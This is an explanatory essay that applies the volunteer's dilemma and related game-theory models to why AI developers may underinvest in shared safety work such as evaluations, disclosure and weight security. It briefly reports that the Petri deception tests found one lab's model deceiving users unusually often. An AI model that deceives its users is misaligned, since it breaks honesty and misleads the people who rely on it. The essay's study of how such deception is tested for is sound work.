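# Diffusion of Responsibility among AI Developers as a Volunteer's Dilemma

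## The volunteer's dilemma and the claim about AI labs

The volunteer's dilemma is a situation in game theory where a whole group benefits if any one member makes a sacrifice. Each member would prefer that someone else make it, but would rather make it than have nobody do so. Economists and sociologists use the game to study why onlookers may fail to help someone. It may also help explain why the companies that train advanced AI models do too little to make them safe.

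Suppose three AI labs suspect that models like theirs sometimes deceive users in ways that ordinary testing misses. A good test for this would take months of researchers' time and a lot of computing power. Once one lab had built and published it, the other two could run it on their own models using very little of either. All three labs would be better off with the test than without it, but each would be best off if another lab built it.

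Something close to this has happened. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source set of tests that anyone can run on any large language model. An "auditor" model generates scenarios for the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for deception and other unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested models from several developers on 181 scenarios and found that Grok 4, a model from the rival lab xAI, deceived users unusually often. That finding was available to xAI for free. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has also used Petri in its evaluations. So labs do sometimes volunteer, and in this case Anthropic had its own use for the work, since it has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

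A published test is a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives the two usual conditions for a public good: one party's use takes nothing away from another's, and nobody can shut others out. A stable climate meets both. A test that a lab kept to itself, or licensed only to paying members, would not meet the second. Public goods invite free-riding, which means benefiting from a good while leaving others to provide it.

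### The payoffs

Let n be the number of labs, b the benefit to each lab if the test exists, and c the cost of building it, with c smaller than b. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) uses the same symbols for the game. A lab's payoff depends on whether it builds the test and whether at least one other lab does.

| | No other lab builds the test | At least one other lab builds it |
|---|---|---|
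| **Build it** | b − c | b − c |
| **Do not build it** | 0 | b |

Suppose b is 10 and c is 4. If the other labs do nothing, a lab gets 6 by building the test and 0 by holding back, so it should build. If another lab is already building, it gets 6 by duplicating the work and 10 by holding back, so it should hold back. Neither choice is best in both cases, so what a lab should do depends on what it expects the others to do.

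An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If no lab builds the test, any lab could raise its payoff from 0 to 6 by building it. If two or more labs build tests, any of them could raise its payoff from 6 to 10 by stopping, since a second test adds nothing. If exactly one lab builds the test, the outcome is an equilibrium, because the builder would fall from 6 to 0 if it stopped and each of the others would fall from 10 to 6 if it built one too. There are n such equilibria, since any of the n labs could be the builder.

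The game has n equilibria in which exactly one lab builds the test, and each lab prefers the n − 1 in which another lab does. *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* (Raub, 2022) describes this conflict as a bargaining problem. Efficiency does not settle it, because the labs' combined payoff is nb − c whichever lab builds the test, and if the labs are identical, nothing else in the payoffs singles one out. If the labs cannot agree and instead all volunteer with the same probability (the symmetric mixed equilibrium), there is some chance that nobody builds the test, and each lab's expected payoff is only b − c, which it could have guaranteed by building the test itself.

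### How it differs from the prisoner's dilemma

Discussions of AI competition often use the prisoner's dilemma, in which not contributing is the better choice whatever the others do. A small change turns the example into one. Suppose that each of the three labs can add a safeguard to its own model at a cost of 4, and that each safeguard lowers a shared risk by an amount worth 2 to every lab, including the one that adds it. Adding the safeguard then leaves a lab 2 worse off, no matter how many others add one. Yet each lab would be 2 better off if all three added a safeguard than if none did, because it would gain 6 from the three safeguards and bear a cost of 4.

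In the volunteer's dilemma, an agreement that names one lab as the builder needs no enforcement as long as that lab believes no other lab will do the work, because it gets 6 by keeping the agreement and 0 by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, every lab gains by breaking the agreement, so the work gets done only if someone penalises the breach or changes the payoffs.

The volunteer's dilemma also differs in how to judge a lab that does nothing. Researchers commonly label volunteering "cooperation" and not volunteering "defection". Raub objects that these labels fit the volunteer's dilemma badly, because whether a choice counts as cooperative can depend on what the others are doing. When one lab is already building the test, the others serve the group well by not building it too. A list of labs that have not done some piece of safety work is therefore weak evidence of a problem, unless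 no other lab has done it either.

### From bystanders to a game

The idea goes back to a psychology experiment described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Students at New York University sat in separate rooms, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom, but every other voice they heard was a recording. One recorded speaker, who had earlier mentioned being prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and ask for help, and the experimenters timed how long the student took to come out and report it. Of the students who thought that only they could hear, 85% reported the seizure before the speaker was cut off, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The samples were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students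 respectively.

The students who stayed in their rooms were worried. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had still not decided whether to help. They suggested that onlookers share the responsibility to act and any blame for not acting, and that each can suppose somebody else is already dealing with the emergency.

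Each "group" in the experiment contained only one real subject, so the experiment did not show that larger groups leave victims without help. Darley and Latané give a formula for the chance that at least one of several independent bystanders responds. Using the response rates at the end of the seizure, the formula gives about 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five. Individuals in larger groups were far less willing to act, but the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure barely changed. However, help would have come more slowly from the group of five.

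The story that prompted bystander research is largely a myth. In March 1964 Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York, and *The New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched for half an hour without calling the police. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) examined the trial records and found no evidence that there were 38 eyewitnesses or that they failed to act. Three people testified that they saw Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing the stabbing. A shout from a window drove Moseley off the first time, and the final attack took place in a stairwell, where the trial witnesses could not see it. Some residents later claimed that neighbours had called the police after the first attack. Manning and colleagues maintain that the bystander research still stands, because it rests on experiments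 and not on the newspaper story.

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) modeled the bystanders' situation as a game in which a single volunteer can provide a collective good and no strategy is always best. He connected the outcome in which nobody volunteers with Darley and Latané's "diffusion of responsibility". In his analysis, the question of what a rational player should do has a definite answer only if the players can communicate freely.

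### Two meanings of diffusion of responsibility

Because of that connection, the phrase now has two meanings. For psychologists, diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less obliged to help, and less guilty about not helping, when others could help. Some economists and sociologists use the phrase for strategic free-riding, in which a person is willing to help but hopes that somebody else will do it first.

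Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, tested whether people in larger groups help less because they feel less duty or because they free-ride. A weaker sense of duty should make more people refuse to help at all, whereas free-riders should help later, after giving others a chance. In the experiment, a "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Bystanders chose in advance how long they would wait. The share who chose to help at once fell from 60.7% with one bystander to 17.9% with two and 11.1% with four. The share who would never help rose much less, from 25% to 28.6% and then 35.3%. Most of the change was delay, which points to free-riding, though a weaker sense of duty may still account for some of the rise in refusals.

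The inference works in that game because the bystanders knew exactly what the victim stood to lose, and anyone who meant to help regardless of the others had no reason to wait while points were lost. Slowness is harder to interpret in the seizure experiment, where the students were confused and some suspected the seizure was fake.

For AI labs, the distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. A lab's executives and researchers may feel less responsible for a danger that four other companies could also investigate. Making particular people answerable for it could restore their sense of duty. A lab that is deliberately free-riding already knows about the danger, and will act only if its costs or benefits change or if it stops expecting another lab to do the work.

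### The claim, and what "underprovided" means

The claim about AI is that developers do too little safety work because each expects another to do it. Safety work here means any activity that lowers the risk from AI at some sacrifice to the developer, such as alignment research (work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend), evaluations, safeguards, disclosure of dangers, or delay.

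The claim that AI labs face a volunteer's dilemma is narrower than the usual free-rider argument. Blomquist and colleagues make the general argument that companies, nations and research institutions may underinvest in safety because they can benefit from what others spend. That would also be true in a prisoner's dilemma. A volunteer's dilemma further requires that a developer would do the work if it were sure nobody else would, and that one developer doing the work is enough for everyone. The second condition holds for what economists call best-shot goods, but not for weakest-link goods, where the least careful developer determines how safe everyone is.

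There has been little direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of studies of safety investment in the AI market, and based its concern about underinvestment on economic theory and research in other fields. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) infers that too little exploratory safety research is done because it has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others. The hypothetical deception test has both features. But the claim depends on what developers expect of one another, which can't be inferred from either feature.

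"Underprovided" can mean less than the developers would jointly choose or less than society would choose, and these amounts can differ greatly. Suppose again that a test is worth 10 to each of three labs, and that it is worth a further 70 to everyone else. If it costs 4, any lab would build it alone. If it costs 20, no lab would build it alone, but the three would split the cost, since together they gain 30. If it costs 50, the three labs would not build it even together, though society as a whole would gain 100. Waiting for another lab can explain only why the test that costs 4 goes unbuilt, because no lab would pay 20 or 50 even if it were certain that the others never would. The claim about AI labs therefore covers only part of the shortfall from what the developers would jointly choose, namely the tests that a lab would build alone if it expected no other lab to build them.

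Economic models of AI competition make the same distinction between joint and social interests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares labs that race with labs that follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, which excludes consumers and any losses outside the labs. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months. Much of that gap comes from competition for commercial leadership, which is a different motive from hoping that a rival will do the safety work.

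Free-riding can even produce too much caution. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide when to release a technology that may be unsafe. A strong first-mover advantage can push both to release it earlier than would maximize their joint profit. Under other conditions, each firm holds back to learn from the other's release, so together they produce too little information about how the technology behaves in use.

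A company can also spend too little on safety when there is no other company to wait for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which a single company supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The supplier may spend less on preventing everyday failures, such as toxic output or bad advice, than would maximise either the industry's profit or the market's welfare, because it does not capture the full value of what it spends. Underspending on safety is therefore not enough to show that a lab is waiting for another lab to act.

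## Which safety work needs only one provider

A lab has a reason to wait for another lab only if the other lab's work would protect it too, which depends on how the labs' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three possibilities. With a summed good, everyone gets the total of all contributions. With a best-shot good, everyone gets the largest single contribution, and the smaller ones add nothing. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the smallest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates these with a city's defenses. The city's safety may depend on the total work that builders put into one wall, on the height of the tallest of several walls, or on the height of a single wall at its lowest point.

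The shared deception test is a best-shot good, and the volunteer's dilemma is the best-shot case in which each player does either the whole task or none of it.

Some safety work, such as protecting model weights, needs every lab to take part. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Suppose three labs hold models of similar capability, and a thief who copied any one of them could do equal damage to all three labs. Protection costs each lab 4, and avoiding a theft is worth 10 to each. If the other two labs protect their weights, a lab gains 6 by protecting its own and 0 by leaving them exposed. If either of the others leaves its weights exposed, a lab that protects its own loses 4. Each lab therefore wants to protect its weights if it expects both of the others to do so, and not otherwise. No lab can free-ride, because none gets the benefit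 without protecting its own weights, but the labs may still fail to act if they doubt one another.

Hirshleifer showed that voluntary provision falls short of the group's optimum least for weakest-link goods, more for summed goods, and most for best-shot goods. The example suggests why. More security requires all three labs to do the work, so the group weighs 3b against 3c, which is equivalent to one lab weighing b against c. A deception test requires only one lab to do the work, so the group weighs 3b against c, but a lab acting alone still weighs b against c and may turn down work that the group would want. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) ran experiments in which people contributed in sequence, and found strong support for the prediction that free-riding is lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot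 goods.

Weakest-link goods become harder to supply when labs' benefits and costs differ. In Varian's analysis, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the whole system's reliability. Adding parties with varied costs makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may have even less reason to make an effort. If reliability instead depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, adding such parties makes the system more reliable, because one of them may have more reason to make an effort than the existing parties do.

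In a correction to the 1983 paper, Hirshleifer also describes intermediate goods, for which every contribution counts but the smallest counts most. Security across labs may be like this, because a thief would probably look for the least protected lab but would also care how good each lab's model is.

### Sorting safety work

Blomquist and colleagues, in their 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sort AI safety in the same way. Their best-shot examples are breakthroughs in robustness and in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification). They treat basic safety and monitoring as a weakest-link problem because unsafe development in one country could endanger the rest, as a disease outbreak can. They say common standards for assessing safety need combined effort from many parties, and warn that developers may move to wherever the rules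 are loosest.

A published alignment method, an open evaluation tool and the disclosure of a danger are best-shot goods, because one lab can provide them for everyone. Securing weights, safeguarding deployed models and showing restraint in training require the cooperation of every developer whose failure could cause the harm. A lab whose models are too weak to help anyone build a weapon cannot undo the safeguards of labs whose models could, so its cooperation on those safeguards is not needed. As more developers reach a dangerous level of capability, the number whose cooperation matters grows.

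Many safety tasks have one stage that a single lab can do for everyone and another that each developer must do itself. For example, one lab can write an evaluation or invent a way to train models not to deceive users, but each developer has to run the evaluation, act on the results, and apply the training method to its own models. The volunteer's dilemma may explain why nobody invents a method, but it cannot explain why a lab ignores one that is already public.

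The two stages also call for different policies. Sandler (2006), who applied Hirshleifer's scheme to military alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, found that the right policy can depend heavily on how contributions combine. For best-shot work, Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on the key technical problems and making sure everyone can use the solutions. That would do little for a weakest-link task, where money or pressure has to reach the least careful developer.

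A single developer can warn everyone of a danger, but can also disclose something that should have stayed private. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* connects AI developers with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the more well-meaning parties act separately on imperfect knowledge, the more likely it is that one of them does something harmful by mistake. If the details of a flaw would help attackers more than defenders, the problem is that too many developers may volunteer to publish them.

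A task can be a best-shot good without being a volunteer's dilemma. To decide whether it is one, it helps to ask whether a lab with no rivals would do the work, whether one lab's work would serve the others, and whether the work would still be worthwhile to the lab after accounting for the competitive position it would lose.

### Would a lab with no rivals do the work?

If a lab would not do the work even without rivals, waiting for a rival to do it cannot explain why the work goes undone. This is true of the tests that would cost 20 or 50. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for parties that gain enough from a public good to supply it regardless of what others contribute. They have powerful states in mind, but a lab could be in the same position.

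Labs benefit from some kinds of safety. In Tsoy's model, businesses that build products on a lab's AI bear the costs when it misbehaves. They can train a safer version on their own data or pay the supplier to do more safety training. The supplier faces no legal liability or direct damage to its reputation, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because its customers will pay for it. A major accident would affect labs more directly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares such an accident to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and suggests that preventing a major AI accident could protect the whole industry's profits by preserving public trust.

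Other harms fall mostly on people outside the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Economists call this an externality, and the report says it is partly why incentives for safety are weak. Even a lab with no rivals might do nothing about such a harm. Making the lab pay for the damage could change that, but telling it that no other lab will act would not.

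A lab also faces no dilemma if it gains enough from doing the work itself. Suppose that building the deception test teaches a lab things about its own model that are worth 5 to it, on top of the 10 that every lab gets from the test. The lab then nets 11 by building and at most 10 by holding back, so it will build the test whether or not another lab does. Some published safety work may be of this kind, so publishing it is weak evidence that a lab would volunteer for a task with no such private reward.

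### Does one lab's work serve the rest?

In the original example a lab gets 6 by building the test, so waiting is better only if another lab's test would leave it with more than 6. Suppose a rival's test misses some of the ways in which this lab's model deceives people, so that it is worth 7 instead of 10, and the work of adapting it reduces that by 2. The lab would get 5 by waiting, so it would do better to build its own. Each lab would make the same calculation, and together they would build several overlapping tests instead of none.

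Secrecy has a similar effect, because a lab gains nothing from a test that a rival keeps to itself. Blomquist and colleagues expect most safety knowledge to spread eventually. They note that researchers in the field have usually shared early drafts and code openly, and they regard intellectual property as a temporary barrier. But knowing about a method may not be enough to use it. One lab's safety staff and computing power are not available to another, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that the expertise needed to apply safety research remains concentrated in a few institutions. A large lab's published method could therefore help other large labs but be of little use to a small one.

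Whether one provider is enough depends on the task and can change over time. A test that only requires sending a model questions and reading its replies will transfer between labs more easily than one that depends on the inner workings of a particular model. A method that transfers well while labs build their models in similar ways might transfer poorly if their designs diverge.

### Is the work still worthwhile after counting lost ground?

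A lab that diverts researchers and computing power from its products to the deception test may release its next model later. A lab that discloses a danger may lose customers to rivals that have kept quiet about the same flaw in their own models. These losses belong in c, along with the direct cost of the work.

If b is 10 and the direct cost is 4, as before, but the lab would also lose 3 to competitors, the full cost is 7. The lab gets 3 by building the test alone, 0 if nobody builds it, and 10 if another lab does. This is still a volunteer's dilemma, although the cost-benefit ratio r has risen from 0.4 to 0.7. If the competitive loss is 8, the full cost is 12, and a lab that builds the test alone ends up with −2. Holding back still gives it 0 or 10, so it does better by holding back whatever the other labs do. The situation stops being a volunteer's dilemma when the competitive loss reaches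 6, because the full cost then equals b.

The work may be just as valuable to the labs as a group with or without a competitive loss, because some of what the volunteer loses goes to its rivals, in the form of customers or a lead in research. If two rivals divide the whole competitive loss of 8 between them, each ends up with 14, and the three labs together gain 26, the same as they would with no competitive loss. If all three labs did the work, none would lose ground and each would get 6, which is better than the 0 they get when nobody acts. But each could then do better by dropping out, so a large enough competitive loss turns the volunteer's dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

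Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, focus mainly on employees who risk their jobs by objecting to unethical work, but they describe a similar problem for companies. For example, removing discrimination against minorities from a hiring tool may make the tool perform worse. They argue that no single company or small group of companies can take on the responsibility for ethical development, because doing so might put it at a disadvantage in the market. They also acknowledge that ethical development is sometimes a selling point. In that case, competition lowers c and may even make the work profitable.

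In some models of AI development, a company always loses more from caution than it gains. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies language models' choices in an idealised race where two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development yields 1.0 if the rival is also safe and 0.6 if it is not. Unsafe development yields 2.4 and 2.0 in the same cases, and moves the company 1.5 times as far towards the finish. Its only drawback is a risk to the company that builds up over the race. Within a round, safety is never the better choice, whatever a company believes about its rival, so waiting for the rival to be safe plays no part in the decision.

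### Safety work that also improves capabilities

Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox": safety measures often need advanced technical capabilities, and developing them can make AI systems more capable. Better interpretability, or understanding of what happens inside a model, could help people supervise the model and also build more powerful ones.

They list kinds of safety work that they think are clearly separable from capabilities:

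- tools that detect harmful or discriminatory output
- protocols for testing safety
- plans for responding to incidents
- tools for auditing and explaining what a system does
- basic controls such as shutdown mechanisms

Their list of closely entangled work contains technical alignment research, evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning, reliability improvements, and methods of "scalable oversight", which aim to keep human supervision effective as systems become more capable. The boundary between the two lists is not entirely clear, since evaluation appears in both. Interpretability is their example of entanglement, but they later name interpretability tools among the things developers could credibly separate from capabilities.

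Entanglement changes the answers to all three questions. If a technique makes a lab's own product better, a lab with no rivals would be more willing to develop it. But publishing the technique would give competitors the same improvement, so the competitive loss would be larger. The lab may do best by developing the technique and keeping it secret. Other labs then cannot rely on its work and may have to repeat it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing results through trusted intermediaries, or publishing the main principles while withholding sensitive technical details. Either could reduce the competitive loss, though withholding details could also make the work less useful to others.

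They also see risks in calling AI safety a global public good. Companies may invest less in safety if people expect them to share advances that they alone paid for. Describing safety as everyone's task may weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states, which is close to what Darley and Latané meant by diffusion of responsibility.

### The race

Much of the literature on AI competition treats it as a race. According to the review *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), researchers who study race incentives largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions, but disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

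*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0.

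The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se on average, because the difference between the two outcomes is e and arises only if the AI is safe. Against that, the team has added ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

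s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity brings the risk down to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

Adding teams usually increases the danger in this model, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the less capable teams are the ones that take risks. If capability matters much more than risk-taking, a risk-taking team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a disaster risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

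The main difference between this model and the volunteer's dilemma is that no team can make another team's AI safe. A team that takes complete precautions makes its own AI safe but becomes less likely to finish first, and the danger depends on the team that finishes first.

Gan's model leads to a similar conclusion about the speed of research. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If one lab slows to the coordinated pace, the one that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, so risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign competitors.

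Restraint can be rational even in a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets too far ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend on the current state of the race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms do better to pace themselves. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as with protecting weights.

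In this model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm. The leader can therefore limit the risk on its own by pausing, even if its rival keeps racing, until the rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

### When some or nearly all developers must act

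Some safety tasks need a minimum number of developers, more than one but fewer than all. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, use such a threshold to study whether researchers will follow voluntary ethical guidelines. They simulate a population of 100 divided into groups of up to 20. A member that follows the guidelines gives up part of what it starts with. If the share of followers in a group reaches the threshold, the group avoids a possible loss. Otherwise, every member risks that loss, including those who followed the guidelines. Over time, members tend to copy others who are doing better.

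Cooperation does best in this model when groups are small, costs are low, and members believe that failure is both likely and serious. In a very large group, one member's choice hardly affects whether the group reaches the threshold, so a member who doesn't cooperate saves the cost and loses almost nothing. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend seeking agreement within small groups, such as individual labs or professional bodies, and on one policy at a time. If one follower is enough to reach the threshold, their game becomes a volunteer's dilemma, with b equal to the expected loss that the follower prevents.

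A threshold set as a share of the group works for agreements that need broad support. It works less well for preventing the theft of model weights, because one stolen copy can do as much harm among twenty labs as among three. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) instead fixes the number of people who can safely fail to act. One of its examples is a hacker who attacks an organisation only if enough employees have ignored its security instructions. For a group of a given size, this is the same game as a volunteer's dilemma that requires several volunteers. But as the group grows, the shirker's dilemma requires more volunteers, while the number in the volunteer's dilemma stays the same.

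Peña and colleagues imagine a large population that forms groups at random, in which behaviour that pays better becomes more common. With b = 10, c = 4 and room for one shirker, their equations give the following results:

| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 7 | Groups of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share who volunteer in the stable mix** | 72% | 85% | No stable mix; everyone shirks |
| **Chance that the task succeeds** | 81% | 71% | 0% |
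| **Share of shirkers at which cooperation collapses** | 72% | 18% | Any |

A larger share of people volunteer in groups of seven than in groups of three, but the task fails more often because it needs six volunteers instead of two. Cooperation is also much more fragile in the larger groups. If the cost of volunteering is lower, cooperation can survive in groups of any size. When the cost is a tenth of the benefit and the task can tolerate one shirker, the chance of success stays above 99% even in very large groups. But universal shirking is always stable too, and as groups grow, a smaller share of shirkers is enough to tip the population into it.

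A safety task is a weakest-link good if it fails when even one developer neglects it. Security and safeguards at AI labs are probably close to this when the possible harm is catastrophic. For lesser harms, such as chatbot-assisted fraud, each developer that adds safeguards may reduce the total damage somewhat, even if others do nothing.

The table matches common safety tasks with the games they most resemble. The volunteer's dilemma fits only the first three tasks, and only under the conditions given.

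| Safety task | Closest game | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building and publishing an evaluation tool | Volunteer's dilemma | One tool can serve many labs, provided that it works on their models and costs less to adopt than to build. |
| Inventing and publishing an alignment method | Volunteer's dilemma, or prisoner's dilemma if it also improves capabilities | One discovery is enough, but publishing it may help rivals so much that c exceeds b. |
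| Disclosing a danger that several labs' models share | Volunteer's dilemma | One warning reaches everyone. A large loss of customers would make silence the better choice, and details that help attackers would make disclosure harmful. |
| Pooling reports of incidents | Summed good | Each report adds to what everyone knows, and no single lab sees every kind of failure. |
| Preventing everyday failures in a lab's own product | Ordinary investment, with an externality | Customers pay for some of the benefit, but part of the harm falls on outsiders. Another lab's work on its own product is no substitute. |
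| Adopting a voluntary standard | Threshold game | The standard takes hold only if enough developers follow it. |
| Securing the weights of dangerous models | Weakest-link good, or shirker's dilemma if a few lapses are tolerable | A thief needs only one copy. |
| Safeguarding deployed models against catastrophic misuse | Weakest-link good | A malicious user can turn to the least protected model that is capable enough. |
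| Slowing or pausing training | Race | Rivals can keep going and take the lead. A leader's pause lowers the risk only until they catch up. |

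## How the number of developers changes the chance that anyone acts

When a task fits the volunteer's dilemma, each new lab might do the work, but it also gives the existing labs another reason to wait. If the labs cannot coordinate and all volunteer with the same probability, the second effect is stronger, so the work is more likely to go undone as the number of labs grows.

### Deriving the result

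Suppose again that the deception test is worth b = 10 to each lab, but that it now costs c = 5, so that the cost-benefit ratio r is 0.5. Each lab builds the test with probability p. As before, building pays b − c for certain, while holding back pays b only if another lab builds. If either option paid more than the other, every lab would choose it outright, and neither "everybody builds" nor "nobody builds" is an equilibrium. The two options must therefore pay the same:

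b − c = b × (1 − the chance that no other lab builds)

It follows that the chance that no other lab builds equals c/b, which is r. There are n − 1 other labs, and each holds back with probability 1 − p, so

(1 − p)^(n−1) = r, and therefore p = 1 − r^(1/(n−1)).

The test goes unbuilt if one lab holds back and all the others do too. Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, a set of lecture slides on game theory, writes this as a product of two chances, (1 − p) × r, which works out at r^(n/(n−1)). With r at 0.5, the formulas give:

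| Number of labs | Chance that a given lab builds (p) | Average number of builders | Chance that nobody builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.70 | 0.497 |

To see why extra labs don't help, suppose the group grows from two labs to five and each lab still builds with probability 0.5. The chance that all four of a lab's rivals hold back would be only 6%, so holding back would have an average payoff of 9.4, compared with 5 for building, and every lab would become less willing to build. Equilibrium returns only when the chance that all four rivals hold back rises to 0.5, the same as the chance that the single rival held back in the two-lab group. Each lab's own chance of building has by then dropped from 0.50 to 0.16, which makes failure more likely.

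The chance of failure never rises above r. Harrington (2001), in *A Simple Game-Theoretic Explanation for the Relationship between Group Size and Helping*, proves that the chance of help falls as the group grows but stays above a fixed minimum. The proof also covers people who like being the only one to help, as long as they would rather not help when someone else does.

The first few rivals raise the chance that no lab builds the test the most. When r is 0.5, a lone lab always builds it, and adding a second lab raises the chance of failure to 25%, but going from ten labs to a hundred adds less than four percentage points. Beyond the first few labs, the cost of building the test matters more than the number of labs. With six labs, the chance of failure is 44%. Halving the number of labs would lower it to 35%, while halving the cost would lower it to 19%.

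### Why each lab's payoff stays the same

In this equilibrium, building and holding back give a lab the same expected payoff. Building always yields b − c, so each lab's expected payoff is b − c regardless of the number of labs. In the example, it is 5 whether there are two labs or a hundred.

The group's loss grows with the number of labs. The labs' combined payoff is n(b − c), as Kopányi-Peuker notes, which is (n − 1)c less than they would get by agreeing on one builder. For ten labs, that means 50 instead of 95. The main reason is that the test so often goes unbuilt, which lowers their combined expected benefits by 46. Duplicated work is not the main reason, since the ten labs spend an average of 3.7 in total on building, less than the 5 that a single agreed builder would spend.

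People outside the industry do worse as the number of labs grows. If the test is worth 70 to them, its expected value is 52.5 with two labs and about 41 with five.

The constant payoff depends on every lab having the same known cost of acting. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) finds that when costs vary and each player knows only its own, average payoffs rise with group size, even where the chance of success does not.

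Diekmann considered "superrationality" as a possible way to avoid the symmetric equilibrium's low payoffs. A superrational player assumes that identical players will reason their way to the same choice, and so picks the probability that would be best if everyone used it. Five superrational labs would each build the test with probability 0.44. The test would go unbuilt only 6% of the time, and each lab could expect a payoff of 7.2 instead of 5. With ten labs, the test would go unbuilt 4% of the time. But superrational play is not an equilibrium. In the five-lab case, a lab that trusted the other four to build with probability 0.44 would get 9 on average by holding back and 5 by building.

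### Is this the right equilibrium for AI labs?

If the labs reach an equilibrium with a single builder, the test always gets built, whether there are three labs or a hundred. The prediction that larger groups fail more often therefore holds only in the symmetric equilibrium.

Harrington finds it natural to expect identical players to behave identically. Osborne finds it hard to see how the one-volunteer equilibria could come about, and asks of the equilibrium in which only player 1 reports a crime, "who is player 1?" Strangers who witness a crime from separate flats couldn't say which of them that is. Witnesses can play the symmetric equilibrium without tossing a coin. Each might have slightly different reasons for calling or not calling the police, known only to that person, and the decision would look like chance to the others.

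The symmetric equilibrium requires accurate beliefs. In the five-lab example, each lab must expect every rival to build with a probability of about 0.16. Harrington acknowledges that the model does not explain how people form such beliefs. Bystanders might learn from experience how often strangers help, but labs may face a particular safety task only once.

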